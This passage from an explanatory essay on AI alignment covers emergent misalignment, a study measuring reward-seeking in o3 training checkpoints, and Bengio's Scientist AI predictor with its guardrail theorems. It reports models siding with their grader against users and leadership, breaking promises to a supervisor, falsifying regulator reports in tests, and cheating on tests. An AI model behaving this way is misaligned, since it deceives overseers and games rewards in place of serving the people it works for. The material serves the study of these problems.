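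Hubinger's argument concerns goals with equal losses, but here the more harmful model had the lower loss. A plausible explanation is that the original model could already represent a harmful speaker, because its training data included text by many such speakers. Making that speaker more likely raises the probability of all the training answers at once. A model that is harmful only about medicine also has to learn to limit its harmful answers to medical questions.

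Emergent misalignment less clearly involves a goal. A model's answers to separate questions can reveal a consistent character without showing that it would pursue a goal over a long task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. The training data were also harmful by design, so a developer who trains on good examples should not expect the same result. Still, the experiments show that a low loss on a narrow task can come with large changes in behaviour on other tasks.

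### When the grader becomes the target

A model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both goals lead to the same behaviour, and the same loss, wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Where the grader is wrong, the second goal leads to a lower loss. Suppose the grader rewards only correct solutions in 980 of 1,000 programming tasks, but in the other 20 it rewards only incorrect code that exploits a flaw in its tests. A model that always writes correct code earns the reward 98% of the time, while one that predicts what the grader will reward can earn it every time.

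In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of behaviour reward-seeking. They measured it by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too. Telling the model what the grader rewards would be unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test. They therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the claim as fact.

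One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. Another copy was trained on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. Teaching only the grader's preference would not have been enough to show this, because a model trying to please users might have inferred that users shared that preference.

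The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The next tests involved conflicts over honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

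| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to the company's leadership, so the late version was honest when its developers supposedly wanted results and dishonest when they supposedly demanded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

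To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: users, the grader or the company's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. One model's shift towards the grader rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it, while the other's rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, reports that this difference matches Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to cheat.

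This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run, but weaker evidence about models in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others, and the versions studied were not the o3 that the public used. In December 2026, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

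The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might value reward for its own sake, or might seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. Both would produce the same measurement. In remarks published with *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning recalls that many people took the model for a simple reward-seeker and found that reassuring, but concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that carry different risks, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

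### Does more varied training help?

Training on varied levels fixed the CoinRun agent, but more variety might encourage reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues explain mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

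If a developer divides a million practice problems equally among ten kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to a million times in both cases, so more variety favors it over narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at first.

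The two results are compatible. Varying the training tasks rules out crude substitutes for the intended goal. When the coin is moved, for example, getting the coin still earns the reward but going right doesn't. But as long as the grader is right, no change of task can distinguish a model that does what the developer intends from one that does what the grader rewards, because both behave the same way.

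Pursuing the intended goal also works in many environments, so the argument doesn't show that training must produce reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only if the grader makes mistakes or if it is easier to learn than the intended goal. Better graders would reduce the advantage that comes from mistakes.

### Is training a search for the lowest loss?

Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that much of this debate rests on a misleading picture of training. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and an agent does not come to want reward just because it receives it. An agent that never tampers with its reward gets no reinforcement for tampering, even if tampering would earn the highest possible score. Turner also argues that the loss is a tool for shaping the model through many small updates, and need not describe the goal that the model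 should have.

Some measurements support this picture. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) studies a common method of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. It finds that the growth of a behaviour depends both on its advantage in reward and on how common it is before this training starts. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers and scores g higher than the alternatives, its average advantage over the whole group is (1 − π)g, and each update strengthens it in proportion to

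π(1 − π)g.

Training reinforces a behaviour that appears in half of the answers about 250 times as strongly as an equally successful one that appears in one answer out of a thousand. If training ends too soon, the model can end up using a common strategy instead of a rarer one that earns a higher reward.

Turner's account also fits CoinRun, where the agent learned to pursue neither reward nor coins. But a model could still learn the wrong goal under this account. If updates strengthen whatever led to reward, they strengthen a wrong goal as much as the right one when both lead to the same actions. This can happen even if training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss.

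Turner's argument counts against the claim that a capable agent must end up seeking reward, but the o3 results suggest that some agents move in that direction. Unlike game-playing agents, language models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and the resulting answers score well, the process Turner describes will make such reasoning more common.

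### Counting the possible goals

A popular argument for expecting a mismatch is that far more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues also use this argument, and Joe Carlsmith gave a cautious version in 2023, in a long study of whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals would give a model a reason to do this, which Carlsmith took as some evidence for the danger, without assuming that all goals are equally likely.

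Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting provides no evidence, because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. There are 10^10,000 ways to sort the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images into ten classes, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training images. Only one of these labelings is right, and their average accuracy is 10%, yet Zhang's networks reached well over 80%. Training does not pick at random from everything that fits, so the number of wrong possibilities is little help in predicting the result.

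This is a strong objection to counting every goal equally. Hubinger answered that we should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. Many more parameter settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one, which could help explain why networks generalise. On this view, the question is whether wrong goals are simpler than the right one.

That version of the argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on description lengths that nobody knows for a large network. If a goal with a description of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L), a ten-bit difference makes the goal with the shorter description about 1,000 times as likely, whether it is the right goal or a wrong one. The lengths depend on how the network already represents the world. "Be helpful" might take many bits to define from scratch but very few in a model trained on a lot of text about helpful people.

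Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate component, where training could put any goal. They may well be right, but a network without such a component can still behave as if it had a goal, as the CoinRun agent did, and that is enough to cause harm.

The experiments are more informative than the counts. Agents sometimes learn the wrong goal in training, as when they learned to go right instead of looking for coins. A small amount of evidence can reverse this, since 2% of levels made a large difference. Neither result gives the probability that a model far more capable than those tested would learn the wrong goal.

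### Models trained only to predict

Most of this evidence does not concern models trained only to predict text. The table separates the findings by the training that produced them.

| Finding | Training that produced it | What the training started from |
|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Reinforcement learning | An untrained network |
| o3 sides more with its grader | Reinforcement learning | A pretrained language model |
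| Bad code leads to general misbehaviour | Log loss on chosen answers | A finished chat assistant |

There is a good argument that pure prediction does little to encourage long-term goals. During pretraining, the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows, so a plan to influence later events can't lower the loss. Reinforcement learning on long tasks does reward planning, since an early action can affect whether a later one succeeds. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what would encourage an objective that extends across training updates, and think the most likely cause is a training setup that requires planning between episodes. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require such planning, and some researchers hope to design training so that it stays that way.

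The argument shows that pretraining does not reward such goals, but it does not show that pretraining removes them. A goal that never affects predictions in training adds nothing to the loss, and one that affects them only on very rare inputs adds almost nothing. Still, something would have to create the goal, and random drift seems unlikely to produce an elaborate plan.

A different goal is more likely to come from the training text. People write to persuade, deceive and get what they want, so a good predictor has to represent goals, but that is different from having them. A model can predict a murderer's next line in a novel without any tendency to kill, just as a novelist can write it. The difference is less reassuring once software lets the model act on its predictions, because predicting an ambitious agent's next action then amounts to taking it.

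Text can also change how a model behaves without showing it an example to copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude tends to cheat its graders but contained no demonstrations of cheating. What the documents said affected how much the models then cheated. The work is preliminary and concerns a tendency to cheat, not a long-term goal, but it means that training with log loss can affect how a model acts as well as what it knows.

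None of these experiments found a purely pretrained model pursuing a long-term goal of its own. This is some evidence that such models are safer in this respect than models trained with reinforcement learning. But further training may remove this advantage, and companies now use large amounts of reinforcement learning on their leading models before releasing them.

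## Can a training target be designed so that a lower loss means a safer predictor?

Ordinary training can reach a low loss without producing a safe predictor, for two reasons. The predictor with the lowest loss may be undesirable, like a language model that repeats popular myths, and predictors that behave very differently can have the same loss. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at his nonprofit LawZero and elsewhere have proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to remove both problems by changing the training target. The new target is a single set of probabilities, the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world.

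### More computation, better answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a suitable objective has only one global optimum, where the predictor gives exactly the posterior probabilities, so more computation should bring "better and more trustworthy answers". They contrast this with language models, in which they see deceptive behaviour increasing with computation.

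Training can aim at the posterior without anyone knowing what it is. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the data, and a computer can often work out both. Suppose two theories have equal priors and give the data probabilities of 20% and 5%. The correct odds are then 4 to 1. If a network gives the theories weights q₁ and q₂, one possible loss is

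[ln(q₁/q₂) − ln(0.20/0.05)]².

This is 1.92 when the weights are equal and zero only when they are 80% and 20%. GFlowNets, a family of training methods that Bengio's group helped develop, extend the idea to sets of theories too large to list.

If a network is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, its lowest possible loss is zero, whereas nobody knows the lowest possible log loss on human text. This target also discourages overconfidence. When two theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training may settle on either. Suppose the theories were equally likely before seeing the data, and one implies that an action has a 90% chance of doing harm while the other implies no risk. A network that settles on the second theory would estimate the risk as zero, but one that matches the posterior would average the two and estimate it as 45%.

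More computation brings a predictor closer to the posterior, but not necessarily closer to the truth. In this example, more computation could never replace the 45% with the right answer, because that takes more data. Bengio and colleagues say that scaling is limited only by computation, since developers can generate unlimited synthetic examples. That applies to how well the network approximates the posterior, but not to how accurate the posterior is.

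Training can also miss a theory. If a third theory with the same prior gives the data a probability of 75%, the correct weights become 20%, 5% and 75%. But if training never samples the third theory, the loss on the other two is still zero when their weights have a ratio of 4 to 1, and the network may give the best theory almost no weight. The 2025 paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests including all the theories that human scientists have proposed, which would help but can't guarantee that nothing is missing.

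### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) sets out a more specific design. Its Predictor takes a question of the form "given x, is y true?" and returns a probability that y is true. Both x and y can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

Most text in the training data is turned into a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements appear as facts. For example, a web page that says swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years becomes a true record of what the page said. The Predictor can then learn from the page without learning to repeat its claim.

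A second component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain each record. These must always include the claim itself, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that gum really stays for seven years, even if no measurement in the data shows whether it does. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables.

The posterior can reject a claim that most pages make. Suppose forum posts repeat the myth that swallowed gum stays in the body for seven years 85% of the time, whether or not it is true, so they provide no evidence. Suppose also that encyclopaedia articles are right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. If nine of ten articles say the gum passes in a day or two and one says seven years, then starting from even odds, the odds against the myth are 9^8 to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

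However, those ten articles would be just as likely if the myth were true and encyclopaedias were wrong 90% of the time. What people wrote about gum cannot rule this out. According to the 2026 paper, other evidence should, because the same encyclopaedias also make claims that measurements confirm, and one fact has to fit many records at once. That seems right for gum but less certain for people's intentions or politics, where nearly all the records are communication acts. The paper treats it as an assumption that developers should test.

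In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the method would not work without some verified facts. Their main purpose is to teach the network what the factual form means, so that people can later use it to ask about other subjects. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a habit learned from mathematics and programs would carry over to psychology. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the Predictor would give uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe failure, but neural networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and fields like psychology would have few verified facts to correct them.

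### No reward for consequences

In the interview, Bengio describes a flaw in older proposals for an AI "oracle". If training rewards a system for predicting the future correctly, the system can gain by changing the future. It might lie now to obtain more computers later, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

The 2026 paper therefore requires training to be consequence-invariant. The loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions may depend on how well a Predictor explains a fixed dataset, but never on what would happen if somebody released its answers. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of an answer. If developers later observe those consequences, they can add them to the data for a new training run.

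Ordinary pretraining already comes close to this, as the last section explained. The new requirement is that every later stage must follow the rule too. Companies could find this hard, because developers normally keep the designs that did well with customers, which is also selection by consequences.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be correct. For each one, the Predictor estimates how likely the bank would be to fail if that forecast were published. The software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then chooses which forecast to publish by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

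The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and the training must treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. Swapping up and down is a symmetry of this world. A Predictor that is unchanged by the swap cannot steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −10. It could still hold the number at zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. The paper also leaves open how closely the formal definition matches the informal rule.

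### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harmful event H with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. For example, an increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. Designers can describe H in ordinary language, and if the description is ambiguous, the posterior should reflect every plausible reading.

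Small risks can add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects add, the odds of H become about 22,000 times as high. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total effect over the whole period of use. It leaves designers to show that limiting each answer's effect also keeps the total within A_safe.

### The accuracy argument

The paper's case for accuracy depends on its Assumption 4.13. Let P be the posterior, Q_t the Predictor after t steps of training, and λ the distribution of questions in use. The assumption is that there are margins δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

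λ( |Q_t − P| > δ_t ) → 0 as t → ∞.

In other words, the share of questions on which the Predictor misses the posterior by more than a vanishing margin goes to zero.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call epistemic caution. For a tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if its probability is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or if its probability is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. If ρ is 10%, for example, it fails when it assigns more than 95% to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. In every failure, the Predictor's probability and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Once δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, all the failures belong to the set of questions whose share goes to zero, so the share of confident answers that the posterior does not support also goes to zero.

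The proof is sound, but its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. An objective that is zero only at the posterior defines where training should end but doesn't guarantee that training gets there. The loss is also measured on the training mixture of questions, which may differ from the questions people ask.

According to the paper, aiming at the posterior turns generalisation into a problem of optimisation, because the same fixed dataset defines both the target and the standard for judging the Predictor when it is used. That would be true if training could check every possible question, but it checks only a finite sample. The Predictor has to generalise to the rest, much as an ordinary model generalises to new examples. In the example with three theories, the loss was zero on everything that training sampled.

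Developers can generate unlimited new questions, so they never need to reuse one, and a low average loss on fresh questions is good evidence that the average loss will be low on others from the same generator. It is no evidence about kinds of question that the generator never produces, and rare kinds still have little effect on the average.

### The loss-band theorem

The paper's safety theorem does not require the Predictor to be close to the posterior. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering anything. It then sorts all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss, say from 0.10 to 0.11, and defines two quantities:

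- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial parameters.
- C_bad is a number such that training never multiplies the dangerous share of any band by more than C_bad.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, let w_B be the probability that the trained Predictor's loss lies in band B. Write D₀(B) for the dangerous share of that band at initialisation and D_t(B) for the share after t steps. Then

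Σ w_B D_t(B) ≤ Σ w_B C_bad D₀(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ w_B = C_bad R_shell.

The first sum is the probability of a dangerous Predictor. The two inequalities use the definitions of C_bad and R_shell, and the last step holds because the weights w_B sum to one. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a billion.

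This bound is the same for a barely trained Predictor as for a nearly perfect one, so the theorem doesn't show that a lower loss means more safety. A simpler argument in an appendix links the two. As the loss goes to zero, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and using it becomes as safe as using the posterior. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces before the loss reaches zero.

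### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

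According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence and the figure is only illustrative. Without independence, the share could be vastly larger. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so a single flaw can cause thousands of errors. If one Predictor in a million cannot recognise gradual manipulation, about one in a million makes all 10,000 errors. Training chat models on insecure code made them give harmful answers on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, which suggests that such broad flaws are plausible.

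The guardrail would also fail if the Predictor had an even simpler flaw, such as answering 50% to every question. Such a Predictor gives the same risk whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out, and the guardrail compares those two risks, so it approves everything for any positive α. The appendix suggests starting training with probabilities near 50%, on the grounds that dangerous errors require low estimates of risk. That would help if the guardrail tested the risk itself, but under the paper's formal rule, a guardrail using such a network blocks nothing. If the chatbot is harmful, R_shell could then be close to 1, because it is the maximum over all bands, including those with a high loss. Designers could avoid this by also limiting the risk itself, or by applying the bound only to the bands where trained Predictors end up, which a second version of the theorem allows.

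Nobody can measure the share in those low-loss bands directly, because a random network has practically no chance of predicting well. The theorem compares trained Predictors with the random networks that happen to have the same low loss. If only one initialisation in 10^1,000,000 has a loss that low, no experiment will ever find it. The paper proposes searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, using sampling methods from statistical physics. It acknowledges that such tests could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not establish it.

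C_bad raises a similar problem. The theorem requires only that it be finite, but a useful bound needs it to be much smaller than 1/R_shell. The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This could happen, because a flaw may persist if it makes the network simpler. The last section's objection to counting wrong goals applies equally to counting dangerous Predictors, and in the theorem the whole difficulty lies in bounding C_bad.

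The appendix also gives a geometric argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. In its simplest version, a Predictor's deviation from the posterior points in a random direction in a space with about one dimension per question. Suppose there are a billion dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for H. On average, one part in 100,000 of the squared deviation lies in those 10,000 dimensions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 1%, the probability is below e^(−29,000,000). If twice the average is enough, the bound is only about e^(−1,900), and adding more questions hardly improves it. By the paper's estimate, training's accidental preferences would add a term to the exponent roughly as large as the number of coordinated errors. With 10,000 errors, that could cancel the second bound but not the first. The paper does not calculate which case applies to any real threat.

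### Giving safety questions more weight

The paper also requires safety questions, those whose answers could affect H, to have a guaranteed share of the training weight. Their average loss is then at most the total loss divided by that share. If the total loss is 0.001 and the share is a tenth, their average loss is at most 0.01. If the loss on each question is its excess log loss, Pinsker's inequality then limits the typical error to about 7 percentage points. In the earlier example of late trains and live cables, the dangerous questions had only a thousandth of the weight, so the same total loss would limit their average loss only to 1, which is a hundred times looser.

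Weighting of this kind can link a lower loss to safety directly. Suppose a harmful plan can succeed only if the Predictor has a loss of at least d on each of a set of questions with total weight w. The plan then requires an overall loss of at least w × d, so it cannot succeed if the loss is below that. This holds without any assumption about initial networks or accidental preferences.

Unfortunately, the weight w can be tiny. If training spreads a tenth of its weight evenly over a trillion possible safety questions, 10,000 of them have a total weight of one billionth. A loss of 5 nats on every one would raise the total loss by only 0.000000005, which no developer could detect. Giving more weight to the questions in a known plan would help, but somebody has to think of the plan first. For an event such as the loss of human control over AI, almost any question might count as a safety question.

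### Is the posterior good enough?

A loss of zero only makes the Predictor match the posterior, and the theorem defines which Predictors are dangerous using the posterior's estimates. Suppose a new solvent is poisonous but the data contain no sign of it, so the posterior puts the risk at 0.1%. A Predictor that gives the same figure is safe by definition, even if the solvent kills people. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that using the posterior behind the guardrail would keep the added risk within A_safe. Their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards.

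Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for a more cautious way to use the posterior. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. The majority may underestimate a danger, but the committee's highest estimate of it is always at least as high as the correct member's.

In practice some theories are more plausible than others, and the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to ignore. The answer comes from a property of Bayes' rule. Misleading data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory, but the expected value of 1 divided by that probability never rises. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight w*. This holds at all times at once, even if each observation depends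 on earlier ones. With the same probability,

true risk ≤ highest risk according to any theory with a posterior probability of at least δw*.

With 1,000 theories that start out equally probable and δ at 5%, the guardrail has to account for every theory with a posterior probability of at least 1 in 20,000.

Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and up to 1,024 theories described the options' rewards. A reward above a certain limit counted as an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games, guardrails that included very improbable theories prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. Guardrails that used only the leading theories allowed frequent explosions. At intermediate settings, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging over the posterior. Even a guardrail given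 the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### The realisability objection

The bound holds only if the true theory is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight, a condition called realisability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note published online, argues that this makes the reasoning circular. Confirming the condition would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate in every respect that matters for harm, and people who could do that would have little need for the guarantee.

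The 2024 paper states the condition explicitly. If the condition fails, the posterior can at best concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, and these can still underestimate a rare danger (see the section on limited models).

The 2026 paper has a better answer because its hypotheses include causal models of any length, written in language, mathematics or code, which should cover any scientific theory that a computer can simulate. These hypotheses also form a countable set, as the earlier proofs require. But this breadth makes the cautious bound nearly useless. If a theory with a 10,000-bit description has a prior weight of 2^(−10,000), the guardrail must include theories with posterior probabilities of around 10^(−3,000), and some of them will predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and the 2026 guardrail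 uses the posterior average instead of the cautious bound.

The objection is therefore strong for a system that answers questions about everything, but it matters much less in a narrow setting such as the game, where people can list all the possibilities.

### What the safety argument leaves out

The 2026 paper excludes several sources of harm:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation;
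- corrections to the accuracy argument for finite data and finite computation;
- agents built on the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting;
- misuse by people, and questions designed to trick the Predictor;
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged.

The first exclusion is large. The theorem would not cover the assistant that was wrong about live cables, because that assistant had no goal and coordinated nothing, even though its error could kill users.

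Excluding agents matters because it is easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. Software can query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry it out. The critical note points out that keeping such software away from the Predictor is a matter of governance, which no theorem about training can ensure. In the interview, Bengio accepts that the conversion is easy and wants to use it. He plans to train the agent and its guardrail as one network, so that the agent does not learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. This would help a careful developer, but it would not stop someone who removes the guardrail. Bengio says that international agreements are needed for that.

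A network might also contain knowledge that never shows up in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's explanations are ordinary sentences whose probabilities anyone can query, and that a misleading explanation would have to stay consistent with many other statements. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some of the network's internal representations may not correspond to any sentence.

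The note also mentions a critic who argues that a system cannot learn about causes without acting. Bengio answers that the Predictor can learn from records of what people and other machines did and what happened next. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative and leave people to carry it out.

### Plans for experiments

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so the main claim remains untested. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had used its methods for approximating posteriors only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

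Bengio described two kinds of test in the interview with 80,000 Hours. In the first, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, they would fine-tune a larger existing model on the new objective. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch.

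Most of the openly available models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces a model's abilities. Bengio hopes measurements will show deceptive behaviour declining steadily as fine-tuning continues, which would be direct evidence that a lower loss of this kind makes a model more honest.
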